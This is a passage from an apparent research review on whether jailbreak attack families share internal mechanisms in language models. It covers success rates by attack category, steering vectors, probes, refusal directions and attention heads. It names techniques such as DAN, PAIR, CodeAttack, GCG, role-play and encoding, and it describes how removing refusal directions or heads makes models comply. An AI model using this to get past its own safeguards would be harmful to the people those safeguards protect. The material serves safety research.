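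Some category boundaries depend on neither mechanism nor form. MLCommons separates "plain" perturbations, which a person edits by hand for one prompt, from "transfer" perturbations, which attackers design for reuse and usually produce by automated rewriting. The same paraphrase could belong to either category, depending on who or what wrote it and why. The model receives identical text in both cases, so any difference in its response is due to randomness. This boundary depends on the attack's history, despite the rule that membership should depend only on what a reader can observe in the prompt.

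### What success rates can show

If categories capture something real about how models fail, we might expect their success rates to differ. The v1.0 benchmark offers some evidence that they do. Maple and colleagues gave eight open-weight models (models whose parameters anyone can download) 264 harmful requests, 24 from each of 11 areas such as violent crime and privacy. Unsafe responses rose by an average of 7.57 percentage points, but the rise differed greatly between categories.

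| Category | Family | Unsafe responses under attack |
|---|---|---|
| Role-play and templates | Overt carriers | 35.7% |
| Direct override | Overt carriers | 12.0–14.9% |
| Wrappers and schemas | Encoding abuse | 32.8% |
| Encoding and Unicode tricks | Encoding abuse | 12.0–14.9% |
| Both perturbation categories | Perturbation | 12.0–14.9% |

The two most successful categories come from different families, and each of those families also contains one of the least successful categories. An attack's family is therefore a poor predictor of how well it will work. Maple and colleagues suggest that attacks succeed more often when they supply a legitimising frame or a structured container than when they alter the surface of the request. The results fit that suggestion, but the distinction does not follow the families in their taxonomy. The sample is also small, with eleven attacks across seven categories,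 so a category's rate may reflect only one or two attacks. The team left the remaining category, content framing and deception, out of the results because its automated judge could not handle the attack.

Errors by the judge are a more serious problem. On a set of responses labelled by people, it marked 16.4% of the unsafe responses as safe and 37.9% of the safe ones as unsafe. Its false-alarm rate must have been lower on the benchmark, because a rate of 37.9% would have led it to flag at least that share of responses in every category, even if all of them were safe, and no category in the table reached that level. Its errors may also have been more common in some categories than in others, especially since encoded or oddly formatted answers are harder to judge. Judging errors alone probably don't explain the gap between about 13% and about 35%, but the exact figures deserve little weight.

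A low success rate can also have nothing to do with safety. A weak model may fail to decode an encoded request and give a harmless reply, while a stronger model may decode it and comply unless its safety training covers that encoding. Maple and colleagues suggest this may explain the low success rate of encoding attacks. Encoding and obfuscation was also the least successful of the seven attack families in *Guarding the Guardrails*, at 9.4%, against a fairly small Italian model. In both cases, the attack might have exploited a gap in safety training if the model had understood the request.

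High rates are ambiguous too. In the v1.0 results, unsafe responses about violent crime rose from 1.56% to 16.67% under attack, while those about sexual content fell from 20.31% to 17.67%. Maple and colleagues attribute the large increases to attacks that disguise requests so that models no longer recognise them as harmful. But the rates would be the same if the models recognised the requests as harmful and answered them anyway.

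Differing rates can show that a distinction between categories affects how models respond, but not that the categories have different internal mechanisms, because a single mechanism can produce both rates if one attack triggers it more reliably. Comparing results across models would be more informative. If two kinds of attack always succeeded and failed on the same models, a shared cause would be more likely, although general differences in how well the models resist attacks could produce the same pattern. MLCommons has withheld the results for each category on each model until it can publish them with margins of error.

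### Can the labels predict which defences work?

The main objection to these schemes is that none of their labels is based on measurements inside a model. Researchers infer the weakness from the prompt, from general knowledge of training and from the fact that the attack worked. Zhou and colleagues acknowledge that current tools cannot directly measure a model's capacity to reflect on what it has written, which is part of their definition of prefix dependency. They also see no principled way to determine how much each weakness contributes to an attack's success when several are present. Steering experiments by Ball and colleagues add to the doubt, since their effects carry over between attacks attributed to competing objectives and attacks attributed to mismatched generalisation.

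Supporters can reply that a diagnosis doesn't need a measurement of the cause if it picks the right treatment. Zhou and colleagues match each weakness with defences:

| Presumed weakness | Proposed defences |
|---|---|
| Gaps in training data | Safety training in more languages and domains; detection of unusual inputs |
| Learned human behaviour | Training on role-play and appeals to authority |
| Attention dilution | Splitting the input into segments; monitoring the model's attention |
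| Prefix dependency | Safety checks during and after generation |

This is a good reply in principle, because the predictions could fail. If training on more languages did not make translation attacks less effective, the diagnosis of a gap in coverage would look doubtful. However, Zhou and colleagues present the pairings as a sketch and leave a systematic study of how well the defences work to later research. GPT-5 detected jailbreaks better when the Sapienza team gave it their taxonomy, but recognising an attack does not test a claim about what would stop it. *Generalization Limits of Reinforcement Learning Alignment* (2026) comes closer to testing a diagnosis. It combines techniques that a model resists individually to see whether the combination falls outside what its safety training covers. Even if the combined attack succeeded, there would be more than one possible explanation, because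 combining techniques can also add conflicting instructions.

The Granada researchers expect a filter for improbable text to catch unreadable strings easily, and tests by Chu and colleagues offer a rough check. The filter in those tests stopped most GCG attacks, which use unreadable strings, but had no effect on TAP, which rewrites requests in readable language. The Granada researchers assign both attacks to lack of robustness, so the presumed weakness did not predict which one the filter would stop. Readability, which is part of an attack's surface form, did predict it. The Granada taxonomy records readability in a finer division below the weakness. The researchers included this division because readable and unreadable attacks need different defences.

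MasterKey and AdvPrompter also fall under the same weakness, but Prompt Guard affected them very differently. These comparisons are somewhat unfair to grouping by weakness, because a filter blocks a prompt before it can exploit the model's weakness. A defence that changes the model's training would be a better test.

Researchers could test this by giving one copy of a model extra safety training on a few ciphers and another copy extra training on conflicting instructions, then trying new attacks of each kind on both. If the labels are right, the first copy should improve mainly against unfamiliar encodings and the second mainly against new role-play and refusal-suppression attacks. If both copies improved equally against everything, the two weaknesses would look less like separate causes. If the first copy improved only against the ciphers used in its training, that would suggest that mismatched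 generalisation is too broad a category to guide a defence.

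## The case that jailbreaks share one internal failure

Some researchers who measure activations argue that unlike prompts defeat a model in largely the same way. If they are right, the boundaries between most attack families mark differences of form, and one defence could cover many families at once. The idea grew out of research on refusal. Arditi, Obeso and colleagues (2024), in *Refusal in Language Models Is Mediated by a Single Direction*, found that refusal in 13 open chat models depended on one direction in each model's activations. If refusal depends on so little, very different prompts might all succeed by interfering with it. The main evidence that they do comes from Ball and colleagues. Other researchers disagree, among them Kirch, Weisser and colleagues (2025), in *What Features in Prompts Jailbreak LLMs?*

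### One vector for each type of jailbreak

Ball and colleagues tested 26 types of jailbreak with 352 harmful requests on seven open models. Four (Vicuna 13B, Vicuna 7B, Qwen1.5 14B and MPT 7B) were fairly easy to jailbreak. The other three, all from the Llama family, resisted most attacks. For each of the first four models, they kept the 12 to 14 types that worked best on it, because a vector built from failed attacks would provide little information about success.

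The average change in activations that a type causes is its jailbreak vector:

v = (1/n) × Σ [a(T(P)) − a(P)]

P is again the request without the jailbreak, T(P) is the request with it, a is the activation at the last token of the instruction in one of the model's middle layers, and n is 282. Subtracting the plain request's activation removes most of the topic-specific part and leaves what the jailbreak adds.

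Every pair of jailbreak vectors had a positive cosine similarity, and each model's mean was between 0.49 and 0.66. Activations in language models tend to point in similar directions, so any two vectors might look somewhat alike. To check for this, the researchers built one vector from harmful questions translated into Italian, which usually failed as a jailbreak, and another from happy and sad statements. Both were less similar to the jailbreak vectors than those vectors were to each other, although the gap was smaller in MPT 7B.

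A similarity of about 0.5 is hard to interpret. Ball and colleagues call their values moderate to high and take them as a sign of a common pattern. Joad, Hawasly and colleagues (2026), in *There Is More to Refusal in Large Language Models*, computed directions for 11 kinds of refusal, found typical similarities of 0.4 to 0.6, and concluded that the directions were distinct. Both readings are defensible. A similarity of 0.5 is far above chance, since two random directions in a space of thousands of dimensions have a similarity near zero, but the vectors are still 60 degrees apart.

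Some of the similarity may also be unrelated to success. Most jailbreaks turn a short question into a long prompt full of instructions, and their vectors probably all reflect that. The Italian vector can't rule this out, because translation neither makes the question long nor adds instructions. A better control among the 26 types was an inverted version of refusal suppression, which keeps the original's layout but permits the model to apologise. It succeeded less than 5% of the time on every model. If its vector resembled the others just as closely, the similarity would reflect layout, but the study built no vector for it.

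### Reversing one jailbreak with another's vector

The transfer test is stronger evidence because it changes the model's activations. For each type of jailbreak, Ball and colleagues took 20 prompts that had succeeded and had not contributed to the vector, so the baseline success rate was 100%. They scaled all the jailbreak vectors to the same length, then reran the prompts while subtracting one vector from the activations at every token position. If two types of jailbreak worked in unrelated ways, subtracting the vector of one should do little against the other.

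Nearly every vector worked against nearly every jailbreak type. The average attack success rate fell to 2.28% on Vicuna 13B, 2.44% on Vicuna 7B, 0.11% on Qwen and 4.53% on MPT. On Qwen, only three of 2,880 attempts succeeded (12 vectors against 12 types, with 20 prompts each). The GCG vector stopped every prompt of every type on the three models where the researchers built one, which shared wording can't explain because GCG prompts end in near-gibberish.

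Subtracting a random vector of the same length left between 57% and 71% of the attacks working on these four models. These figures overstate how well random vectors block attacks, because some of the drop came from damage to the answers. In one case the steered model produced only a line break. Subtracting a jailbreak vector usually led to a direct refusal. On the Llama models, where few attacks worked and the samples were small, subtracting jailbreak vectors reduced average success to between 0% and 18%, compared with 57% to 85% for a random vector.

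Adding jailbreak vectors instead of subtracting them produced attack success rates of 27% to 93%, depending on the model and the vector, compared with at most 19% for a random vector. *Refusal Direction is Universal Across Safety-Aligned Languages* (2025) reports similar two-way control in several languages, including German, Japanese and Thai, using a vector that runs from harmful prompts the model refused to those that bypassed refusal.

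The transfer test covered fewer families than the figure of 26 types suggests. Ball and colleagues left out two standard ciphers and conversations of several turns. They included simpler disguises, such as dropping vowels, but built no vectors for them because these attacks succeeded less than 20% of the time on every model. Payload splitting, which breaks a request into pieces, was one of the few obfuscation attacks in the test, and vectors from other types mostly reversed it on the two Vicuna models. But the taxonomies separate encoding from role-play more consistently than they do any other family, and the study offers very little evidence on whether that boundary is real.

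### Perceived harmfulness as the shared part

To explain what the vectors had in common, Ball and colleagues hypothesized that jailbreaks weaken the model's representation of a request as harmful, so the model doesn't refuse. They computed a harmfulness direction by contrasting harmful questions with harmless versions that kept most of the same words. On every model except MPT, the jailbreak vectors pointed partly away from this direction. They also measured how similar the activations were to the harmfulness direction at each token. With a plain harmful request, the similarity rose steeply towards the end of the instruction. With a successful jailbreak, it was lower at that point.

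However, the size of this reduction did not match how often a jailbreak worked. The two attacks that lowered perceived harmfulness most both hide the request among unrelated writing tasks, and one succeeded only about a third of the time on Vicuna 13B. A role-play attack that lowered it much less on Qwen succeeded about 96% of the time. A supporter could say harmfulness only has to fall below some threshold, after which further reduction makes no difference. That would explain the first case but not easily the second. Ball and colleagues suggest that in such cases the model may recognise the harm but fail to act on it, or that the instruction to help may take priority.

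A follow-up experiment measured how much of the transfer depended on harmfulness. The researchers removed the harmfulness direction h from each jailbreak vector v and repeated the test with what remained:

r = v − [(v · h) / (h · h)] × h

If h = (1, 0) and v = (−3, 4), then v · h = −3 and r = (0, 4), which removes the jailbreak's effect on harmfulness and keeps its other effect. If transfer depended entirely on harmfulness, r should transfer no better than a random vector.

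| Model | Success with full vectors | With harmfulness removed | With a random vector | Share of advantage lost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Vicuna 13B | 2.28% | 47.95% | 66.15% | 72% |
| Vicuna 7B | 2.44% | 39.74% | 56.54% | 69% |
| Qwen1.5 14B | 0.11% | 29.58% | 61.25% | 48% |
| MPT 7B | 4.53% | 6.57% | 71.43% | 3% |
| Llama 2 13B | 0.00% | 58.31% | 80.29% | 73% |
| Llama 3.2 3B | 14.07% | 35.37% | 57.22% | 49% |

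The last column shows what share of the vectors' advantage over a random vector disappeared. For Vicuna 13B it is (47.95 − 2.28) / (66.15 − 2.28), or 72%. The table omits Llama 3 8B because the paper's figures for it conflict. The summary gives 35.37%, but the detailed results average 18.75%.

Harmfulness accounted for most of the transfer on the Vicuna models and Llama 2, about half on Qwen and Llama 3.2, and almost none on MPT. *Steering Language Model Refusal with Sparse Autoencoders* (2024) cites the original transfer result as evidence of a common "harmfulness" direction. That interpretation fits some of these models much better than others. Ball and colleagues conclude that harmfulness suppression is central but not the only component.

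MPT might be a real exception, or the researchers might have measured its harmfulness direction badly. They derived the direction from one kind of contrast and acknowledge that it may miss part of how a model represents harm. Their examples give slight evidence of a bad measurement. Adding the direction made the other three easily jailbroken models refuse a harmless question, but MPT gave a short disclaimer and then answered normally.

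Removing the harmfulness component from the jailbreak vectors barely changed how similar they were to one another, even on models where it greatly weakened their ability to reverse attacks. Much of the similarity therefore comes from something that contributes less to reversing attacks than harmfulness does, so cosine similarity alone is a poor guide to whether two attacks share a mechanism.

### Jailbreaks that use images

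Vision-language models, which accept images as well as text, provide a separate test. They often refuse a harmful request in plain text but answer it when it comes with an image. Wei, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding and Defending VLM Jailbreaks via Jailbreak-Related Representation Shift*, defined a jailbreak direction that runs from the model's average activation on harmful inputs it refused to its average activation on those it answered. For each new input, they measured how far the image had moved the activation along this direction, and cancelled any movement that passed a threshold.

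They estimated the direction separately from three datasets of harmful requests and used each version on all three. The table gives attack success rates for the model LLaVA-1.5-7B.

| Tested on | No defence | Direction from HADES | Direction from MM-SafetyBench | Direction from RedTeam2K |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| HADES | 84.9% | 12.4% | 13.2% | 13.6% |
| MM-SafetyBench | 81.4% | 11.7% | 10.1% | 10.8% |
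| RedTeam2K | 49.8% | 21.9% | 20.5% | 20.2% |

A direction estimated from one dataset worked about as well on the other datasets as their own directions did. Directions also transferred between kinds of harm. For example, cancelling movement along a direction estimated only from requests about violence cut jailbreak success on requests about animal harm from 76.7% to 4.1%. Across five categories of harm, success on the categories not used to estimate the direction fell from 77–92% to 4–25%. Cancelling an equal amount of movement along a random direction had almost no effect.

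Transfer from violence to animal harm, though, shows only that the direction doesn't depend on the topic of the request. Attack families differ in how the request is made, and they could still work through different mechanisms. The HADES direction's effect on five purpose-built attacks is more relevant. It cut their success rates from 64–85% to 9–15%, and the five included attacks that transform the image and one that shuffles the text and picture. These attacks all involve images, and the method does not address text-only jailbreaks, so the finding can't be combined directly with that of Ball and colleagues.

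The two studies also disagree about what the shared failure is. Wei, Li and colleagues argue that the model still recognises the harm but fails to refuse. They point out that many successful replies contain safety warnings, but this is weak evidence because their list of warning phrases includes stock expressions such as "please note that", which also appear in harmless answers. Their better evidence is that successful jailbreaks remain clearly separate from both harmless and refused inputs in the model's activations, which suggests that information about harm survives the attack. *Minionese* (2026), a study of language model safety across languages, describes experiments that support the same view. If one group of attacks hides the harm and another blocks the response to it, each group may share a failure, but there would be at least two failures.

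### Do the attacks share only a last step?

The transfer test could succeed even if the jailbreaks had little in common until the end. Every successful jailbreak ends with the model answering when it should have refused, so a strong enough push towards refusal would reverse them all, even if they reached that point by different routes. Similarly, a handbrake can stop both a car that is rolling downhill and a car with a jammed accelerator, although the two cars have different faults.

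Experiments on refusal support this objection. Joad and colleagues computed 11 directions from very different reasons to refuse, including danger, missing information and questions that assume the model has a body. Adding any of them to Gemma 2 9B, at the strength they chose, made it refuse at least 92% of the requests it should refuse and at least 93% of the harmless ones. Results on two other models were similar, except that the direction for incomplete questions was weaker. A direction learned from incomplete questions can therefore block an answer to a dangerous one. In *AlphaSteer*, Sheng, Shen and colleagues (2025) treat this lack of selectivity as the main drawback of steering as a defence, since a direction that stops jailbreaks can also block answers to ordinary questions.

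Steering vectors that weren't built from refusals or jailbreaks can also affect attack success. Li, Fastowski and colleagues (2026), in *Analysing the Safety Pitfalls of Steering Vectors*, built vectors for traits such as sycophancy, openness and self-awareness, and steered six models with them during a prefix-injection attack. In five of the models, the vector's cosine similarity to the refusal direction explained at least 85% of the variation in its effect on attack success. The smallest model, Qwen 3B, showed no clear relationship. Removing the part of each vector that lay along the refusal direction reduced its effect on attack success. The jailbreak vectors may transfer for the same reason. If so, their transfer would show that each vector opposes refusal, but not how each attack produces that effect.

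The most important of Ball and colleagues' controls is the random vector, which rules out the possibility that any disturbance of the same size would stop the attacks. But a random vector is almost certain to lie nearly at right angles to the refusal direction, so it barely pushes towards refusal. Testing the objection requires a vector that pushes towards refusal but has no connection with jailbreaks. The Italian and happiness vectors might have helped, but Ball and colleagues only compared their similarity and did not steer with them.

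Adding the vectors to cause jailbreaks is also inconclusive, because any vector that opposes refusal should do that. The harmfulness experiment is inconclusive too. Its harmfulness direction comes from contrasting harmful with harmless questions, and Li and colleagues use essentially the same contrast to obtain what they call the refusal direction. Removing it from a jailbreak vector may therefore remove the vector's effect on refusal, which should weaken transfer whether or not the attacks reduced perceived harm. Because activations at the end of the instruction might reflect the decision to refuse, Ball and colleagues repeated their harmfulness measurements with an average over all the tokens. They found a similar but generally weaker pattern. This supports their interpretation to some extent, since an average over the whole prompt should depend less on the final decision.

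The side effects of steering are another reason for caution. Subtracting the vectors lowered accuracy on MMLU, a general-knowledge test, by up to 2.8 percentage points on the Vicuna and MPT models, up to 5 on the Llama models and 16 on Qwen. Qwen also had the most complete transfer among the four easily jailbroken models. A stronger intervention on Qwen would explain both results. The steered models' refusal rate on harmless requests would be more informative, but the study tested for side effects only with MMLU.

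The image experiments answer the objection better. Wei, Li and colleagues cancelled only the movement that the image had caused along the jailbreak direction, instead of adding a push of fixed size. At each layer, this returns the activation to where it would have been along that direction with the text alone, so it can't force a refusal by overshooting. The correction also left LLaVA-1.5-7B's scores on two tests of ordinary ability unchanged and lowered its score on a third by half a point. The weakness is that their direction runs from refused inputs to successful ones, so it may describe only the outcome that all the attacks share, not how each attack produced it.

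Near-total transfer also makes it harder to build a taxonomy, because when almost every vector stops almost every attack, the results give little basis for grouping the attacks. On Vicuna 13B, the difference between types was slight. No prompt still worked after the vector of its own type was applied, and just under 3% still worked after the vector of another type was applied. The differences are larger once the harmfulness direction is removed from the vectors. On Qwen, what remained of the vectors left between 3% and 85% of attacks working, depending on which attack type the vector came from. But the pattern changes between models. The remaining vector from one role-play attack left 62% of attacks working on Vicuna 13B and 14% on Qwen, so groups based on one model might not hold for another.

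A weaker version of the transfer test could separate the two explanations. Researchers could subtract just enough of each vector to reverse about half the attacks of its own type, then test the same amount on the other types. If the attacks share most of their mechanism, each vector should work about as well on other types as on its own. If they share only the last step, each vector should work best on its own type, and types that respond to each other's vectors might form a family.

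## The case that jailbreaks exploit several internal failures

If all jailbreaks cause the same internal change, a classifier trained to recognise this change in some attacks should also recognise it in others. Kirch and colleagues tested this, and their classifiers often failed on unfamiliar attacks. They concluded that different attack methods exploit different features of a model's activations. Later work provides better evidence for this view by measuring a model's recognition of harm separately from its tendency to refuse, since an attack can disturb one without the other.

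### Predicting success from the prompt

Kirch and colleagues built a set of 10,800 "jailbreak attempts" by applying 35 attack methods to 300 harmful requests and adding the 300 requests in their original form. The methods include role-play, dictating how the reply begins, ciphers, faked example dialogues and machine-optimised strings. The researchers ran every prompt on five open models, and an automated judge decided whether each reply fulfilled the harmful request.

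They then trained probes to predict whether an attack would succeed from the activation at the prompt's last token, averaged over all layers. A linear probe computes w · x + b, where x is the activation and the weights w and b come from training, and predicts success if the result is positive. The researchers also used two non-linear probes, a small neural network and a small transformer, which can learn combinations, such as a feature that signals success only when another is absent. The training data contained equal numbers of successes and failures, so guessing would be right half the time.

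For the main test, they left each of the ten most successful attacks out of training in turn. The ranges in the table cover the three types of probe.

| Model | Attacks that succeeded | Accuracy on known attacks | Mean accuracy on held-out attacks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 7B | 6% | 70–77% | 47–61% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 8% | 86–88% | 55–62% |
| Llama 3.2 3B | 5% | 81–83% | 55–64% |
| Ministral 8B | 36% | 87–89% | 74–79% |
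| Qwen2.5 7B | 12% | 79–81% | 41–51% |

On known attacks, the probes were more than 80% accurate for three models and at least 70% accurate for the other two. On held-out attacks, mean accuracy was below 70% for every model except Ministral, and individual probes often did worse than guessing. Kirch and colleagues infer that the attacks exploit "distinct, non-overlapping" features. They add that universal features might exist in a form their probes could not detect.

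### Why a probe can fail on a new attack

A probe's failure to transfer between attacks is weak evidence that they work by separate mechanisms, because a probe learns whatever distinguishes successes from failures in its training data. Suppose most successful attacks in the training set are role-plays that weaken the model's recognition of harm, and most failures are ciphers. A probe could score well by detecting a role-play character in the prompt. It would then wrongly predict failure for a new attack that has no such character but weakens the recognition of harm in the same way. *harmfulness directions in olmo*, a post about an open family of models, similarly warns that directions can score well on familiar data by exploiting wording or structure.

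An earlier version of the study shows that such shortcuts were available. In 2024, Kirch and colleagues plotted Gemma's activations and found that they clustered by attack method, which they took as a sign that the methods may exploit distinct mechanisms. But a model has to represent a JSON list differently from a fictional dialogue just to read it, so clusters would probably appear even if every attack succeeded for the same reason.

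The accuracy figures may also understate what the probes learned. Each held-out attack in the 2025 study had 300 test prompts, one for each request, so the test sets probably didn't have equal numbers of successes and failures. Suppose an attack succeeds on 30 of the 300 prompts, and a probe gives all 30 a higher score than any of the failures. If its cut-off is too low and it marks 180 prompts as successes, it will correctly classify the 30 successes but only 120 of the 270 failures. Its accuracy will be 50%, although it ranked the prompts perfectly. A measure of ranking would show whether the probes had learned nothing about the new attacks.

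The 2024 version, which covered only Gemma, did use balanced test sets. Its linear probe was 93% accurate on known attacks but averaged 64% on held-out ones, and its non-linear probe fell from 87% to 59%. Unbalanced data therefore doesn't fully explain the poor transfer. But a bad cut-off can still lower accuracy on a balanced set, because a probe that puts every prompt from a new attack on the same side of the cut-off will be right exactly half the time, however well it ranks them.

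It is harder to explain why Ministral's probes transferred better. Kirch and colleagues note that the model lacks safety fine-tuning, which may be why. Its probes also had more than twice as much training data as any other model's, because more attacks had succeeded against it. The amount of data can't be the whole explanation, since Qwen had the second-largest training set and the worst transfer. Ministral's successful transfer is still more informative than the other models' failures, because a probe can't consistently predict the results of a new attack unless that attack shares something with the old ones. The features in Ministral are therefore unlikely to be entirely separate.

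Interventions guided by the non-linear probe could raise average compliance with 100 plain harmful requests from 21% to 41% or lower it to about 5%. This adds evidence that the probe had found something that affects the model's behaviour as well as predicting it. But the result doesn't show that different attack methods rely on different features, because the probe was trained on all the methods together and the test requests contained no jailbreaks. If anything, a single probe that can move compliance both ways fits the single-failure view better. To test for separate mechanisms, researchers could steer with a probe trained on one family of attacks and see which other families this stops. Ball and colleagues did something similar with their jailbreak vectors, nearly all of which worked across types.

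### Recognising harm without refusing

Another way to argue for several failures is to identify parts of the model that could fail separately. Zhao, Huang and colleagues (2025), in *LLMs Encode Harmfulness and Refusal Separately*, looked for two such parts by comparing activations at the last token of the user's instruction and the last token of the full prompt, which includes a few formatting tokens that chat software adds after the instruction.

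They used four groups of plain instructions: harmful ones the model refused, harmful ones it mistakenly accepted, harmless ones it accepted, and harmless ones it mistakenly refused. At the end of the instruction, the model's activations for the mistakenly accepted harmful instructions were close to those for the refused harmful ones. At the end of the full prompt, they were close to those for the accepted harmless ones. The mistakenly refused harmless instructions showed the reverse pattern. The activations therefore seemed to track harmfulness at the earlier position and the model's decision at the later one.

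The researchers acknowledge another explanation in a post summarising *LLMs Encode Harmfulness and Refusal Separately*. The later position might also represent harmfulness, and the model might have made its mistakes by misjudging the instructions. To distinguish between the two explanations, they steered the model while asking it whether a request could cause harm. It had to answer "Certainly" if so and "No" if not. Adding the harmfulness direction to a harmless request changed the answer from "No" to "Certainly", while adding the refusal direction generally left it at "No". They concluded that, of the two directions, only the harmfulness direction changes the model's judgement.

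The second half of that conclusion is less secure. Presentation slides by Zhao and colleagues include the opposite case, a harmful request for which the right answer is "Certainly". Adding the refusal direction produced "No". The direction seems to favour "No" whatever the request, so a "No" to a harmless request doesn't show that the model's judgement was unchanged. When a reader asked about this in the comments on *LLMs Encode Harmfulness and Refusal Separately*, the researchers replied that the direction may simply elicit words of refusal. Still, the test shows that the two directions have different effects, and their cosine similarity in Llama 2 was only about 0.1.

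Jailbreaks generally lowered the refusal signal, but some left the harmfulness signal strong. Zhao and colleagues used the harmfulness signal to build a detector that reads a model's activations. On persuasion attacks that had jailbroken Qwen2, the detector was 75% accurate, compared with 17.8% for Llama Guard 3, a separate model trained to detect harmful content. So in many of these cases, the model's activations still contained the information that the request was harmful, even though the model answered it.

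They also found that harmfulness directions varied between kinds of harm, while refusal directions were more consistent. This is a reason for caution about the experiment by Ball and colleagues, who removed a single harmfulness direction from their jailbreak vectors and may have left other parts of the harmfulness signal in place.

### Three attacks with different signatures

In *HARC*, Chua, Wu and colleagues (2026) provide the most direct evidence that attack families differ inside a model. They obtained a harmfulness direction and a refusal direction from 300 harmful and 300 harmless prompts, using the same two positions as Zhao and colleagues. They then measured where successful jailbreaks of Llama 3.1 8B fell along each direction. The table shows the results at the end of the prompt in a late layer, where the two directions were most distinct.

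| Attack | Technique | Harmfulness signal | Refusal signal |
|---|---|---|---|
| DAN | Gives the model a persona | High | Low |
| PAIR | Rewrites the request | Low | High |
| CodeAttack | Disguises the request as code | Low | Low |

Qwen2.5 7B showed similar patterns. The persona attack left the harmfulness signal high and lowered the refusal signal, while rewriting had the opposite effect. If one internal change explained every jailbreak, these attacks should have shifted the two signals in roughly the same way. Chua and colleagues measured all three attacks the same way, so the difference can't come from comparing different models or methods of measurement.

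However, the study includes only one attack for each technique, so it can't show whether other role-play attacks resemble DAN. Its measurements are also correlations, so they don't show that a low signal caused an attack to succeed.

PAIR is also puzzling, because the model answered even though its refusal signal was high at the end of the prompt. Chua and colleagues write that all three attacks commit the model to complying before it can refuse, but this doesn't explain why the high signal didn't prevent the answer. Perhaps the signal captures only part of the decision, or perhaps something else overrides it.

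The differences between attacks also shrank once the model began to answer. Over the first 32 tokens of the reply, both signals were about as strong for DAN and PAIR as for other harmful replies. For CodeAttack they were weaker, but still stronger than for harmless replies. So a model may represent the harm in its own answer even when it doesn't represent the harm in the prompt. Grouping attacks by activations at the end of the prompt might therefore separate PAIR from DAN, while grouping them by activations at the start of the reply might put them together.

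### More than one direction for refusal

PAIR's high refusal signal would be less puzzling if the usual refusal direction captured only part of refusal. Wollschläger, Elstner and colleagues (2025) argue in *The Geometry of Refusal in Large Language Models* that refusal depends on more than one direction. Subtracting average activations gives only one direction for any layer and position, so they ran an automatic search for more. Adding a direction had to make the model refuse harmless requests, and removing it had to make the model answer harmful ones while leaving ordinary answers largely unchanged.

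They then looked for whole regions of such directions, which they call cones. A cone contains every mixture of N basic directions with weights that are not negative:

r = λ₁b₁ + λ₂b₂ + … + λ_N b_N, with every λ ≥ 0

With two basic directions at right angles, for instance, the cone is a quarter of a plane, and every direction inside it should control refusal. The researchers found cones of up to five dimensions in models from the Gemma 2, Qwen2.5 and Llama 3 families. When they tested 256 directions sampled from each cone, more performed poorly as the number of dimensions rose, especially in smaller models, so the higher dimension counts are less reliable.

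The directions in a cone could all affect the same later computation, so a cone alone does not show that there are several mechanisms. Wollschläger and colleagues found that removing one direction from the activations weakened another in later layers, even when the two were at right angles. They therefore set a stricter test called representational independence. Two directions pass if removing either one leaves the activations' cosine similarity to the other unchanged at every layer tested.

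Several directions came close to passing this test and still controlled refusal, though each new one had a weaker effect than the last. In Gemma 2 2B, removing several together overcame refusal more often than removing one, and removing four or more had a greater effect than removing the standard direction. This supports the claim that they affect different aspects of refusal.

However, the study examined refusal rather than attack families. It shows that a model could fail in several ways, but not that role-play exploits one and encoding another. The researchers did test whether a prompt could suppress one of the new directions. Strings machine-optimised to do so succeeded, and they jailbroke the model 36% of the time, but this doesn't show whether ordinary jailbreaks suppress that direction. The researchers also acknowledge that they searched for all the directions using the same target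 answers, which may have limited how different the directions could be.

### Signals that survive an attack

*Robust Harmful Features Under Jailbreak Attacks* (Yin, Han and Li, 2026) gives a more detailed picture of how a model can retain signs of harm and still comply. It examines attention heads, the components in each layer that carry information from one word position to another. Yin, Han and Li tried about 10,000 attacks on Llama 2 7B and Llama 3 8B, including GCG, AutoDAN, PAIR and many-shot attacks. They kept only the pairs in which the model refused the plain request and answered the jailbreak, 378 for Llama 2 and 176 for Llama 3.

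The study measured how much each attention head contributed to the refusal direction on harmless requests, plain harmful requests and successful jailbreaks. Most heads did not distinguish harmful requests from harmless ones clearly enough to be classified. The rest fell into three groups.

| Response to a jailbreak | Llama 3 (416 heads) | Llama 2 (480 heads) |
|---|---|---|
| About the same as to the plain harmful request | 80 | 43 |
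| Weaker | 21 | 20 |
| Stronger | 17 | 19 |

The heads that weakened were mostly in the first four layers, and those that strengthened were mostly in later ones. To test whether the weakened heads mattered, Yin and colleagues suppressed them on plain harmful requests, which the models normally almost always refused. Llama 3 then complied 99.5% of the time and Llama 2 83.7%. When the same number of randomly chosen heads were suppressed, the models complied only 4.0% and 10.2% of the time. A small set of components can therefore control refusal, although the researchers stress that real attacks may also work in other ways.

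Much of the activity related to refusal remained in the middle layers. Its average strength under attack was 56% of the level for plain harmful requests on Llama 2 and 72% on Llama 3. But this measure ignores sign, so a strong push away from refusal counts as much as a strong push towards it. Suppressing the strengthened heads reduced the average strength by only 18% on Llama 2 and 14% on Llama 3, so those heads are not the only source of this activity.

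The activity that survives an attack may also be partly a response to the text the attack adds, rather than to the harm in the request. Yin and colleagues traced each head's response back to the words of the prompt. The two groups of heads responded similarly to the original request, but the added text weakened one group's response and strengthened the other's. Testing harmless requests with the same added text would help show whether the strengthened heads are responding to the harm or to the added text.

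The study gives some support to both sides. It shows that a jailbreak can suppress some parts of a model's safety response and leave others active. But it combined several kinds of attack before identifying the heads, so it doesn't show whether each kind weakened the same 20 or so heads, which would favour a shared failure, or a different subset, which could mean there are several failures.

### Several causes, one decision

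In their main experiments, Kirch and colleagues measured what predicts an attack's success, while Ball and colleagues measured what reverses it. Both results could be right if different causes contribute to the same decision.

As a simplification, suppose that a model's refusal score is the strength of its harmfulness signal minus the pressure to comply, and that the model refuses if the score is above zero.

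| Prompt | Harmfulness signal | Pressure to comply | Refusal score | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plain request | 5 | 2 | 3 | Refuses |
| Attack that hides the harm | 1 | 2 | −1 | Answers |
| Attack that adds pressure | 5 | 6 | −1 | Answers |

A probe trained only on attacks that hide the harm could learn that a low harmfulness signal predicts success. It would then wrongly predict that the attack that adds pressure will fail. Yet raising the refusal score by 2 would stop both attacks. So in the same model, probes can fail to transfer between attack types even though steering vectors transfer.

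If the refusal score were easy to read from the activations, however, a probe trained on many attacks should have found it and transferred well. The probes may have read the activations too early. In the 2024 version of their study, Kirch and colleagues used the last token of the instruction, where Zhao and colleagues found a representation of harmfulness but not of refusal, so the decision to refuse may not yet have formed. Alternatively, the probes may have relied on easier clues that happened to work for the training attacks.

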